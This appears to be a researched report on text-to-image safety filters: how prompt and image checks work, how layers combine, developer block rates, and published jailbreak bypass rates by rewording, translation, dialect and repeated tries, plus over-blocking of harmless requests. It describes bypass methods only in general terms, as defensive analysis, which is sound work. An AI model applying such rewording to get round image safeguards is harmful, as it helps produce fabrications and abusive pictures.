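DALL·E 3 passed its prompts to CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with their captions. Recognising the subjects is usually enough to make the match, so an encoder trained this way can capture little of a caption's grammar. It gives "a dog chasing a man" and "a man chasing a dog" very similar vectors, and the image model may draw either scene for either prompt. A language model trained on large amounts of text can normally tell the two apart.

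Even a filter that interprets a prompt correctly may allow one that leads to a forbidden picture, or block one that would have produced a harmless picture. Villa and colleagues found that differences between DALL·E 3's language model and its encoder let some forbidden pictures through.

Newer designs should have less of this problem. The image generator OpenAI released in March 2025 is part of GPT-4o, the model that handles the conversation, so it can use the language model's understanding of the request. However, the safety checks are still separate models, and even a perfect understanding of the prompt doesn't determine every detail of the picture.

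### Image filters

Image filters use three main methods.

The first compares the picture's vector with stored concepts. CLIP can convert both words and pictures into vectors, and a picture of a beach gets a vector similar to that of the word "beach". A developer can therefore write down a forbidden concept, store its vector and measure how close each new picture comes to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

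similarity = (p · c) / (|p| × |c|),

where p is the picture's vector, c is the concept's vector and |p| and |c| are their lengths. With the two-number vectors p = (0.8, 0.6) and c = (1, 0), the similarity is 0.8. A threshold of 0.75 would block the picture.

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, found that the filter that came with the original Stable Diffusion compared each generated picture with 17 stored concepts, each with its own similarity threshold. If a picture exceeded any threshold, the user got a black image. Three more concepts concerned young children, and a match with one of these made the other thresholds slightly stricter. The developers published the concepts only as vectors, so people could run the filter but couldn't simply read its category list.

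The second method is a trained classifier, which scores the picture much as a text classifier scores a prompt. Because it learns from labelled pictures, it can pick up visual distinctions that are hard to put into words. Some classifiers have a single purpose, such as the one for detecting images of child sexual abuse that OpenAI (2026) published details of in November. A specialised classifier may be of little use for anything else. Zhang and colleagues found that a pornography filter made almost no difference to pictures of blood.

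In the third method, a model that can process both images and text checks whether a picture breaks a written rule. OpenAI's current image filter is a model of this kind, which the company calls a safety reasoning model. Google's ShieldGemma 2, which other developers can download, checks pictures against policies on sexual content, dangerous content and violence.

According to the *ShieldGemma model card*, Google tested the model on about 500 examples for each policy. The share of examples that broke the policy was 39% for sexual content, 67% for dangerous content and 32% for violence. Violations are far rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the model's refusals will be correct in the test than in practice.

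An image filter can catch a forbidden picture however the user worded the request, including when the image model added the forbidden part unprompted. But it can check only what is visible, and it runs after the picture has been generated, so refusing obvious cases at the prompt stage saves time and computing power.

Image filters also block harmless pictures. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that GPT Image 2 refused a request that ChatGPT always accepted, even with moderation set to "low". The user asked for six pictures and received none. The error message gave the category as "sexual" and the stage as "output", meaning that the check on the finished pictures had blocked them. *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's forum, reports that the generator had begun refusing ordinary fashion pictures of swimwear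 and sleepwear. These complaints don't show how often such refusals happen, but they suggest that the boundary between sexual content and ordinary clothing is hard to set.

### How layers combine

Suppose a prompt filter and an image filter each miss 10% of forbidden pictures. If their errors are independent, the image filter will miss 10% of the pictures that the prompt filter missed:

share missed by both = 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

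If two filters each miss the same 10% of harmful pictures, the second adds nothing and 10% still get through. In general, the share that both filters miss is the share the first misses multiplied by the share of those pictures that the second also misses.

Filters tend to make the same errors when they are trained on the same labels or given similar instructions. A prompt filter and an image filter are less likely to share errors because they examine different things. The image filter can catch an obviously violent picture that came from a vague prompt, and the prompt filter can catch an explicit prompt that would produce an ambiguous picture.

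OpenAI's results for the 685 forbidden pictures that Images 2.0 made in the standard mode show how far the two checks' errors overlapped:

| | Prompt check caught | Prompt check missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image check caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image check missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

Both checks missed 27 of the pictures. They would have both missed about 20 if their errors had been independent, and 87 if the prompt check had missed everything that the image check missed. The prompt check caught 69% of the pictures that the image check missed and 78% of those that the image check caught, so their errors were related, but only weakly.

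In the "thinking" mode, the image check missed 107 of 464 forbidden pictures. Both checks missed 58, close to the 56 expected if their misses were independent. But each check was weaker than in the standard mode. The image check's recall fell from 87.3% to 76.9%, and the prompt check's fell from 77.2% to 47.8%. The prompt check's recall probably fell more because the thinking mode had already made safe pictures from many of the plainly worded requests.

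OpenAI's automated grader judged each picture ten times, which reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones. If the grader and the image check both miss some kind of forbidden picture, those pictures are not counted among the 685, and both checks look better than they are. The totals also combine many categories, so the checks could make the same errors more often in some categories than in others.

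Extra layers also add wrongful refusals. If two filters each refuse 2% of harmless requests, together they refuse 2% if they make the same mistakes and about 4% if their mistakes are independent. Independence makes a second filter more useful against harmful requests, but it also means more harmless ones are refused. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of GPT-4o, wrongful refusals more than doubled when the chat model could also refuse requests.

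### What developers report

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards for its image generators up to Images 2.6. For the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and recorded whether each one led to a safe picture, a block or a forbidden picture that reached the user. The card divides the results by category, and these are the results for the main version, Sunburst. The last column is calculated from the two before it. It leaves out requests that ended in a safe picture and shows the share of the rest that the filters blocked.

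| Category | Safe picture (%) | Blocked (%) | Forbidden picture shown (%) | Blocked, as share of blocked and shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 99.4 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 97.1 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 96.2 |
| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 | 100.0 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 | 95.2 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 | 96.3 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 93.8 |
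| Wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 78.1 |
| Other | 74.5 | 23.9 | 1.64 | 93.6 |
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 95.3 |

The filters blocked nearly nine in ten prompts for sexual content. In most other categories, the generator usually made a picture that OpenAI's automated system labeled safe. A picture with that label may be a softened version of the request, a failed attempt at it or something harmful that the policy doesn't forbid, and the figures don't separate these cases. This matters most for political content, where 90.4% of prompts led to a picture labeled safe.

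The filters did worst on wrongdoing, which covers violent and nonviolent crime. Of the requests that were either blocked or produced an unsafe picture, they blocked about 78%, compared with at least 93% in every other category. A diagram or document may help someone commit a crime without looking suspicious, whereas nudity is visible in the picture. The true share of harmful requests blocked could be lower in any category, because some of the blocked requests might have produced harmless pictures.

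Some of the categories are small. The percentages for political content correspond to one failure in 282 prompts, and the percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. With no failures in 39 prompts, the true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 7%.

The share of forbidden pictures that reached users fell from 1.64% with Images 2.0 to 1.09% with Images 2.5, but the drop was not statistically significant in OpenAI's test. With the same test, OpenAI did find that the newer generator made safe pictures more often and needed fewer blocks. The clearest improvement was therefore in what the model drew, not in how well the filters caught the remaining forbidden pictures. The 2025 card for GPT-4o included the number of permitted requests that the filters refused, but the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't. Readers therefore can't tell how much the low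 failure rates depend on over-blocking.

Google describes several of the same kinds of safeguard. For Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind filters and labels the training data to reduce harmful content. Its model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, adds that internal safety teams helped develop the model and ran safety evaluations and adversarial tests. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a newer Google DeepMind model that edits video, lists "advanced production filters" as a safeguard applied after training.

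Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* reports that Imagen 4 did as well as Imagen 3 or better in tests for violence, hate and sexual content. This comparison can't be converted into a block rate or recall, and its value depends on how well Imagen 3 did. Imagen 3 refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts in tests by Cheng and colleagues, so Imagen 4 could match it and still fail to refuse many of them.

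## How often reworded requests get through

### A ban on two names

In March 2024, Midjourney began blocking pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump ahead of the US presidential election. Its founder said he didn't want to spend all his time policing political speech, Nover reported. Three months later, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to get Midjourney and ChatGPT to make misleading pictures of Biden, Trump and four European leaders.

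The Center for Countering Digital Hate's announcement *AI election misinformation* (2024) reports that Midjourney produced misleading pictures in 50% of the tests on Biden and Trump and in 40% of all tests. ChatGPT did so in 3.3%. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests or the rule for deciding what was misleading. The 3.3% could mean one failure in 30 tests or two in 60, so ChatGPT's true rate could have been 10% or more. But even with only 30 tests per service, Midjourney would have failed 12 times and ChatGPT once, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

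If the researchers divided the tests evenly among the six politicians, Midjourney failed in about 35% of those on the four Europeans. Its failure rate would then have been higher for the two men whose images it had banned than for the Europeans, whom its announced ban didn't cover. Perhaps the image model was trained on more photographs of American presidents. The Center got pictures by rewording prompts that Midjourney had refused, so the ban did stop some plain requests. But it didn't change the image model, which could still draw both men.

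A ChatGPT request that got past one check could still fail, because the chat model could also decline it or remove the politician's name. This probably explains most of the difference. In *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*, a March 2024 Associated Press story carried by Value the Markets, a researcher at the Center called Midjourney "almost unique" because it both allowed pictures of the candidates and was good at making them convincing.

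### Rates from 2023 to 2026

Published bypass rates range from almost nothing to nearly 90%. *SurrogatePrompt* (Ba, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reported that 88% of its reworded prompts for pictures of politicians with weapons got past Midjourney's filter. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) reported success rates of 49% to 74% on four current services, using only ordinary language. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, September 2026) used software to search for prompts that would produce nudity and reported far lower rates when people judged the pictures.

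| Study | System | What counted as a success | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues | Midjourney (2023) | Filter accepted the prompt | 88 |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Grok | Restricted picture, by automatic checks and inspection | 63 |
| | Sora | Same | 61 |
| | Gemini | Same | 59 |
| | Qwen | Same | 58 |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | At least one of three pictures explicit, judged by people | 13.3 |
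| | Nano Banana 2 | Same | 9.5 |
| | GPT Image 2 | Same | 3.3 |

The four rates from April are averages over five kinds of rewording, with 150 attempts at each kind on each service. (Four of the 20 underlying rates can't be right as printed, because they don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 150. The errors are too small to matter.)

The three studies in the table targeted different images and counted success in different ways, so the figures of 88% and 3% are not evidence of a fall in the success rate.

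### What a bypass rate counts

Midjourney accepted 88% of the reworded requests, but an image classifier marked only 53% of the resulting pictures as unsafe, so the bypass rate was about 47%. Even an unsafe picture may not be the one the user wanted. In a larger set from the same study, the classifier marked 81% as unsafe, but only 38% were both unsafe and a close match to the intended politician's face, which is the figure that matters most to someone trying to make a fabrication.

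Success rates also depend on the number of pictures made per prompt. The abstract of the April paper gives a success rate of "up to 74.47%", which comes from an old version of Stable Diffusion with a laboratory checker, not from any of the four services. That figure counts a prompt as a success if at least one of four pictures succeeded. With one picture per prompt, the same test gave 54.95%. Kharlapenko and colleagues made three pictures per prompt, so their rates per picture would be lower than their rates per prompt, at about 1.1% for GPT Image 2 if the three results were independent.

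Laboratory filters can be much easier to beat than live ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained two earlier attack methods against an image model with a loose filter, and the methods succeeded with 8% and 13% of pictures. When they tightened the filter's threshold without changing the image model, both rates fell to zero. A high success rate against a laboratory filter may therefore mostly reflect how loose that filter was.

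Success rates varied most with the judge used to score the pictures. One earlier method succeeded with 73% of prompts according to its own automatic judge, but with 7% according to a stricter one that Kharlapenko and colleagues had checked against human labels. They also tested several common judges on pictures that people had labelled. On pictures from Nano Banana 2, one widely used nudity detector found 5% of the real violations. Another model found 95%, but about seven in ten of the pictures it flagged weren't violations.

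People are better judges than the automatic one, but not perfect. The research team did the labeling itself, and its members agreed only moderately about nudity and less about other subjects. The results for those other subjects are therefore less certain, but they differ too much from the nudity results to ignore. Most of the figures below are estimates that take the automatic judge's count and reduce it by the share of its flags that people rejected in a sample.

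| Category | DALL·E 3 (%) | Nano Banana 2 (%) | GPT Image 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Self-injury | 0.9 | 47.0 | 11.2 |
| Graphic violence | 5.4 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Hate | 32.9 | 21.3 | 31.0 |
| Suicide | 10.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

GPT Image 2 was the hardest of the three to get nudity from, but about three in ten prompts for hateful pictures worked on it. Quoting only the nudity rate would make its filter look much stronger than it is. Comparisons between generators are less reliable because the researchers used a different model to write the DALL·E 3 prompts for self-injury and violence.

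The choice of category and the stricter definition of success probably explain much of the gap between the 59% for Gemini in April and the 9.5% for Nano Banana 2, another Google generator, in September. Mustafa and colleagues relied on existing safety checkers and their own inspection, and some of the pictures they counted may fall under exceptions in the companies' policies. The September figures are the better guide for nudity, though the April figures are better evidence that services often accept borderline requests.

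Bypass rates can go out of date as companies change their filters. Ba and colleagues reported their findings to Midjourney in August 2023, and the company said it would take them into account. They also describe an earlier automated method that had succeeded 57% of the time on DALL·E 2, after an average of about 24 queries. Its published prompts didn't produce forbidden pictures on Midjourney. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tried the method on DALL·E 3 three years later, human reviewers confirmed no violations. They also found that companies had often fixed the weaknesses behind prompts that used to work. But their own search still found new ones, so the fixes had blocked particular wordings without stopping rewording in general.

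### English, Dutch and other languages

Translation is also a form of rewording, and many users write in a language other than English for ordinary reasons. For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Pladet (2024), in *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation*, compared English and Dutch on DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The test used 500 plain prompts in each language on each of two topics, violence and sexual content. Pladet then had a language model reword every prompt that a system had blocked, and tried again. These block rates are calculated from the thesis's counts:

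| System and topic | Plain, English (%) | Plain, Dutch (%) | Reworded, English (%) | Reworded, Dutch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, violence | 45 | 66 | 79 | 77 |
| DALL·E 3, sexual | 95 | 94 | 90 | 80 |
| Stable Diffusion, violence | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion, sexual | 58 | 11 | 75 | 37 |

Some block rates are higher for reworded prompts than for plain ones because the reworded columns include only prompts that had already failed once.

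Writing prompts in Dutch generally didn't help them get past DALL·E 3's filter. The service translated Dutch prompts into English before generating an image, and it blocked more of the plain violent requests in Dutch than in English. Only the reworded sexual prompts got through noticeably more often in Dutch (20%, compared with 10% in English).

Pladet also graded the pictures by hand. Over both rounds, DALL·E 3 accepted about 15% of the sexual requests in English and 25% in Dutch, but only five of the 500 English requests and seven of the 500 Dutch ones led to a picture with any nudity. The bypass rate was therefore about 1% in both languages.

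For violence, about 31% of the English requests to DALL·E 3 and 24% of the Dutch ones produced a picture of people using force to cause harm. Most of these pictures came from the plain prompts, so the generator's main weakness on violence was accepting undisguised requests.

The table's figures of 58% and 11% for sexual prompts on Stable Diffusion probably reflect the model's poor understanding of Dutch rather than a weak filter. The filter checks the finished picture, not the prompt, and 98% of the pictures made from plain Dutch sexual prompts contained no nudity, so it had little to block. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports the same effect with Chinese prompts: older image models seemed safe only because they didn't understand the request, while newer ones understood it and made more unsafe pictures. As image models learn more languages, this accidental protection disappears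 and filters have to block more.

The thesis is also limited because one person judged what was unsafe, both models are now old, and Dutch is closely related to English and common online. Results might be worse for languages with less text to learn from. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment on a chat model in which translating harmful requests into such languages raised the bypass rate from under 1% to 79%, though that experiment tested text rather than images. Newer safety models reportedly cover 17 or even 119 languages, but much of their training data is machine-translated English, which can miss insults and threats that exist only in the other language.

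Mixing languages can also get a request past a filter. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image safety in the Global South, tested Google's ShieldGemma on prompts containing words from other languages. About 39% of the requests it flagged in English passed in the mixed version, although the number of such cases was small.

Even the dialect of English a prompt is written in can affect whether a filter catches it. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts in five dialects and tested three text filters. OpenAI's moderation service caught 30% of the harmful prompts in standard American English, 27% in African American English and 25% in Jamaican English. The rates are low partly because many of the prompts, which came from T2I-RiskyPrompt, concern subjects, such as logos, that the service isn't designed to catch.

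Another filter wrongly flagged 16% of harmless prompts in standard American English and 44% of the same prompts in Chicano English. Most speakers of that dialect aren't trying to get around the filter, so wrongful refusals are a bigger problem for them than harmful requests getting through.

Companies that use public test sets can easily miss such differences. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) found that only 1.6% of the prompts in the sets it covered were in a language other than English. Out of almost 115,000 prompts, 136 were in Dutch.

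### Ten tries instead of one

Most bypass rates describe a single prompt, but a user can try again. If a filter stops a share b of tries and each try is independent, then

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − bⁿ.

For a filter that stops 90% of tries, the chance over ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

| Tries | Filter stops 90% of tries | Filter stops 99% of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
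| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

Repeated tries aren't independent. In the laboratory test behind the 74.47% figure, 55% of prompts succeeded with one picture. If tries were independent, about 96% would have succeeded with four. The real rate was much lower, presumably because some prompts worked nearly every time and others almost never did. But someone who rewords a request after each refusal can learn from the refusals, so later tries may do better than the first.

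Account limits reduce n. If a service suspends an account at its third refusal, someone facing the 90% filter gets at most three tries, and the chance of success falls from 65% to 27%. A second account would raise it to 47%, so the limit works best when new accounts are hard to get, for example because each one needs its own payment method.

Suspending people for repeated refusals can also lock out harmless users. If a filter wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests and the service suspends people after three refusals, however far apart, about 8% of users would lose their accounts within their first 100 harmless prompts. Counting only refusals within a short period would spare most of them. It would still catch some people who reword a harmless request to get past a mistaken refusal, because the company can't easily tell them from people trying to get past a correct one.

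Services differ in how strictly they respond to repeated blocked requests. In March 2024, Midjourney issued an "abuse alert" after a second blocked request for a picture of the candidates, according to Value the Markets. OpenAI seems to have been more lenient with developers. Pladet's tests of DALL·E 3 through the programming interface that year finished despite more than 2,700 refusals. Kharlapenko and colleagues sent 4,000 requests for nudity to each of three generators, so any limits those services had didn't stop them.

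### How many people keep trying

Defenders of these filters reply that researchers are more persistent than most users. They say most people give up or ask for something else after a refusal, so the block rate on the first try reflects ordinary use better than the result of a long search for a wording that gets through.

The reply is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. None of these studies followed ordinary users after a refusal. A total of rejected requests, such as the one OpenAI published for the 2024 US election, doesn't show how many people tried again or whether they succeeded. The companies could find this out from their own records.

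The number of people who get a forbidden picture depends on how many keep trying after a refusal. Suppose 1,000 people want one from a service whose filter stops 90% of tries, each independent of the others. If everyone gives up after one refusal, about 100 succeed. If 100 of them are willing to make ten tries each, about 65 of those succeed, along with 90 of the other 900, for a total of 155. The filter still stops about 85% of people, compared with 35% if everyone were willing to make ten tries. But in this invented example, the persistent tenth of users get more than 40% of the forbidden pictures.

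People who keep rewording a blocked request may be the ones most likely to do harm with the image, since someone who is only curious can give up. A person planning a fabrication needs only one convincing picture, which can reach millions of people without another request to the generator.

Mustafa and colleagues note that online communities share wordings that work, so a person can succeed on the first try with a wording that took someone else many. Midjourney's public gallery had the same effect in 2024, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate found misleading pictures of politicians there, displayed with the prompts that had produced them. Sharing also makes a wording easier for the company to find and block, which may be one reason so many old prompts no longer work. How well this protects people depends on whether the company acts before the picture has spread.

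## Harmful pictures that no listed category names

Some harmful pictures show nothing that a filter forbids, so a plain request for one passes without rewording.

### Topics and claims

An image filter can find nudity or a severed limb from the image alone, but whether a picture is a fabrication usually depends on its caption. The same realistic picture of ballots in a rubbish bin could illustrate an article about distrust in elections, or someone could post it as a photograph of last night's count.

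People can use genuine recordings to support false claims. Michigan Public (2024) describes a film that used real surveillance footage of ballot drop boxes to argue that "ballot mules" had stolen the 2020 US presidential election. Investigations and court cases found no evidence of this, and the film's distributor later apologised and retracted it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate collected similar cases with generated pictures. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion beside the Pentagon spread online, and the stock market dipped briefly before officials confirmed there was no blast. Smoke next to a building is also an ordinary subject for a film poster. Another picture, of Donald Trump at a cookout, apparently came from an account labeled as parody only in its profile. Copies without a fact-check drew up to 369,500 views from people who may never have seen that profile.

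Companies can still ban deception in their policies. Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the written rules of five providers and found that four explicitly prohibited it. They argue that such a ban is hard to apply because people disagree about how much exaggeration or omission is misleading, and the answer changes with culture and politics. Even if everyone agreed, that wouldn't help a filter that runs before anyone has written the image's caption.

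### What low coverage does to a good filter

A filter stops a share of harmful requests equal to coverage times recall, and the rest go through:

share of harmful requests still served = 1 − coverage × recall.

That share is the sum of the unlisted requests, 1 − coverage, and the listed requests that the filter misses, coverage × (1 − recall). The figures below are illustrative.

| Coverage | Recall | Served because unlisted | Served because missed | Total served |
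|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 5% | 55% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 9% | 19% |

With coverage of 50% and recall of 90%, the service still fulfils 55% of harmful requests. Raising recall to 100% lowers this only to 50%, while raising coverage to 90% lowers it to 19%. At the starting point, each extra percentage point of recall stops another 0.5% of harmful requests, and each extra point of coverage stops another 0.9%. If adding a point to either measure takes the same effort, improving the lower one stops more harmful requests.

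If the filter also refused a tenth of the unlisted harmful requests by chance, perhaps because they contained a banned word, the first total would fall from 55% to 50%.

Companies publish figures for recall but not for coverage. A company can measure recall with prompts drawn from its own categories, but to measure coverage it needs harmful requests collected without reference to those categories. With the combined recall of 96.1% that OpenAI reported for Images 2.0, a filter would let through roughly 52% of harmful requests if coverage were 50%, and roughly 14% if coverage were 90%.

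In its card for Images 2.5, OpenAI warns that greater realism could allow more convincing fakes of "real people, places or events". It doesn't report results for invented places or events separately, though the political category may include some. OpenAI also says it now evaluates real harm instead of only matching pictures to a list of categories. That could reveal unlisted harms, but only if some test prompts come from outside the list.

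A filter can also miss a whole subject. To identify the 17 concepts in Stable Diffusion's original filter, Rando and colleagues encoded a long list of candidate words and looked for vectors that matched the filter's. They recovered 15 of the concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, so the filter did not block violence or gore, and changing its thresholds could not have fixed this. Its stricter rules for images of children applied only to sexual content, so violent pictures of children passed too.

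Leaving out gore was a serious gap but an easy one to close, because gore is visible and a developer can add a concept for it. A developer can't add a similar concept for fabricated events, because whether an event happened isn't visible in the picture.

### Election scenes in 2023 and 2024

The Center for Countering Digital Hate ran the clearest test of coverage in February 2024, an audit of four generators that it published in March. Half of the 160 runs were about the two presidential candidates and half were about voting.

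After testing the plain prompts, the researchers spent a day practising on unrelated prompts, then tried five rewordings of each original prompt and kept the best picture. Three researchers judged the results. A run counted as a failure if the picture matched the basic request, at least two judges thought it looked realistic without obvious errors, and at least two thought it could mislead.

The Center's report gives percentages for each generator and for the voting scenes. The counts below are calculated from those percentages, and the candidate results are the totals minus the voting failures.

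| Generator | Candidate scenes | Voting scenes | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 13 of 20 (65%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Image Creator | 0 of 20 (0%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| DreamStudio | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0 of 20 (0%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| Total | 19 of 80 (24%) | 47 of 80 (59%) | 66 of 160 (41%) |

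Nearly all of the gap between 24% and 59% comes from ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator, the two services that blocked the candidates. Together they failed in none of 40 candidate runs and 26 of 40 voting runs. Midjourney and DreamStudio, which didn't block the candidates, together failed in 19 of 40 candidate runs and 21 of 40 voting runs. That small difference suggests that the gap isn't mainly due to anonymous voting scenes being easier to draw convincingly than two famous faces.

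Image Creator's results fit the formula well. If its list covered the candidates but none of the voting scenes, coverage was 50% for this set of prompts. Recall was 100%, so the service could fail in at most half its runs. It failed in 38% rather than 50% because five of the voting runs didn't produce a convincing picture. But the researchers chose the mix of prompts, so the 50% isn't an estimate of coverage in ordinary use.

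ChatGPT Plus is a less clear case because OpenAI's written rules at the time named "ballot-boxes" and "protests" as well as politicians, which covered some of the voting scenes. Its 11 failures, all from reworded prompts, may therefore be due as much to the filter missing listed content as to gaps in the list. For Image Creator, the Center's report reproduces four misleading voting pictures made from essentially the original wording.

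All these rates come from the best result of several tries, so a single request would have succeeded less often. The Center also called the voting pictures disinformation before anyone had attached a claim to them. One of its 20 voting prompts was for a picture of hundreds of people waiting to vote, which is a normal sight on election day. A newspaper could use that picture honestly, and a service that refused to make it would be over-blocking.

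Midjourney responded by blocking both candidates' names. The company had just 11 employees, according to *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump*, an Associated Press story carried by PBS, so a quick fix was understandable. But only half of Midjourney's 26 failures involved the candidates, so even a perfect ban on images of both men would have left 13 failures in 40 runs, or 33%.

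An earlier test found the same weakness. In July 2023, Logically's *New Research Reveals Scale of Threat Posed by AI-generated Images* reported that Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion accepted more than 85% of prompts for images that would serve as evidence for false or misleading claims. The claims included a stolen election in the United States, hacked voting machines in India and migrants "flooding" into the United Kingdom.

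For the United States, Logically tested 22 claims, and all three generators accepted 20 of them (91%) at the first attempt, according to The Next Web (2023). Midjourney and DALL·E 2 refused pictures of the investor George Soros, the politician Nancy Pelosi and an announcement of a new pandemic, while Stable Diffusion accepted everything.

Logically's 85% is the share of prompts that generators accepted, whether or not the pictures were convincing, so it can't be compared with the Center's 59%. Most of the pictures were far from photorealistic. In 2023, this poor image quality limited the harm from prompts that the filters missed, but that protection has weakened as generators have improved.

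In VOA's *Image-Based AI Tools Can Help Sow Mistrust in Elections, Report Finds*, Kyle Walter, who wrote Logically's report, called generating evidence for false stories a "major blind spot". He wanted the companies to recognise specific harmful stories, not to moderate everything. His approach still relies on a list, and the filter can't act on a story until someone adds it.

### What the published rules cover

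Companies have since rewritten their policies. The table compares five companies' published rules on seven subjects. "Rule" means a ban on something users do or make. "Broad rule" means only a general ban applies, such as one on fraud or on violating other people's rights. "Software" means the company describes an automatic measure for at least part of the subject.

| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Midjourney | xAI | Meta |
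|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Rule, software | Rule, software | Rule | Rule, software | Rule |
| Violence | Rule, software | Rule, software | Rule | Rule | Rule |
| Named people | Rule, software | Rule, software | Rule | Rule, software | Rule, software |
| Elections | Rule, software | Rule | Rule | Broad rule | Broad rule |
| Forged documents | Broad rule | Broad rule | Broad rule | Broad rule | Broad rule |
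| News branding | Broad rule | Broad rule | Broad rule | Broad rule | Broad rule |
| Company logos | Broad rule | Broad rule, perhaps software | Broad rule | Rule | Broad rule |

The software measures are mostly in the top three rows, where the violation is visible in the picture or the prompt contains a name. The rules on deception depend mainly on the user's behaviour.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit fraud, impersonation, election interference and the use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* also lists fake endorsements and "deceptive synthetic media" as examples of banned campaign material. None of these rules mentions forged documents or news logos, although OpenAI's test category for wrongdoing may include some forgeries.

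Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans violence and hate speech as kinds of content, but its bans on misinformation and misrepresentation depend on deception. Of the five entries on misinformation and misrepresentation, four end with the words "in order to deceive", and the fifth concerns fraud and other deceptive actions. Software that can look for a kind of content still has no way to look for an intention that the user hasn't mentioned.

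Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a support page on enforcement, similarly distinguishes between generating content and using it. Its examples of misuse include *attempting to generate* child sexual abuse material but *using* generated content for fraud. Google can detect an attempt to generate something from the request, but fraud happens after the picture is made, often on a site that Google doesn't run. People who repeatedly break the rules may lose access, but that doesn't take back the pictures they have already made.

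Google Cloud publishes a list for software developers of the 13 categories behind its filter's error codes for Gemini images. They include sexual content, violence, hate, celebrities and personal information. None is for elections, false news, forged documents or news branding. The list doesn't fully show what the filter catches, because two of the categories are "other" and "prohibited content".

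Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, which cover an older family of generators, add a category for "third-party content" that may include logos. Imagen can also score a prompt for political content, but the guidelines list no filter for it and say that Google doesn't filter on everything it scores. They also say that edited pictures can mislead people, a problem Google addresses with metadata labels instead of a filter.

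Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* include a rule that the app should avoid producing certain false content, such as false disaster alerts and inaccurate news about ongoing violence. This rule at least concerns the output rather than the user's purpose. But it covers only serious harm to health, safety or finances, so an invented picture of election fraud might not qualify. To apply the rule, the system would still need accurate information about what had really happened.

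Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* ban pictures made to spread misinformation, deceive people or influence an election. The policy archive ConductAtlas recorded the misinformation and election rules as still in force in September 2026. Midjourney says it blocks some inputs automatically but doesn't say which, so it gets no credit for software in the table. Midjourney also warns users that a request can break the rules even if the filter allows it.

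xAI's *SpaceXSI Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits deceptive impersonation, sexualised changes to real people's pictures and violations of trademark law. In an earlier 2026 version, xAI's *Terms of Service* also banned defrauding people and misleading them about the use of AI. After an outcry in January 2026, the company added a technical block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The speed of that change was possible partly because software can look for a bikini.

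Meta's rules are similar. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* names violence, terrorism and child exploitation, and the terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Meta Terms of Service* forbid impersonation and misleading content. The software check in the table covers only photographs that users supply of themselves for AI pictures. Meta (2025) compares these with live photographs to verify that they show the same person.

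### Rules on paper and rules in use

A filter doesn't always block what the published rules ban. Digital Watch's *Meta under fire over AI deepfake celebrity chatbots* reports that a Reuters investigation found Meta's tools had produced sexualised pictures of celebrities without their consent. Meta admitted that it had failed to enforce its policies. Those policies already covered such pictures, so listing more categories wouldn't have helped.

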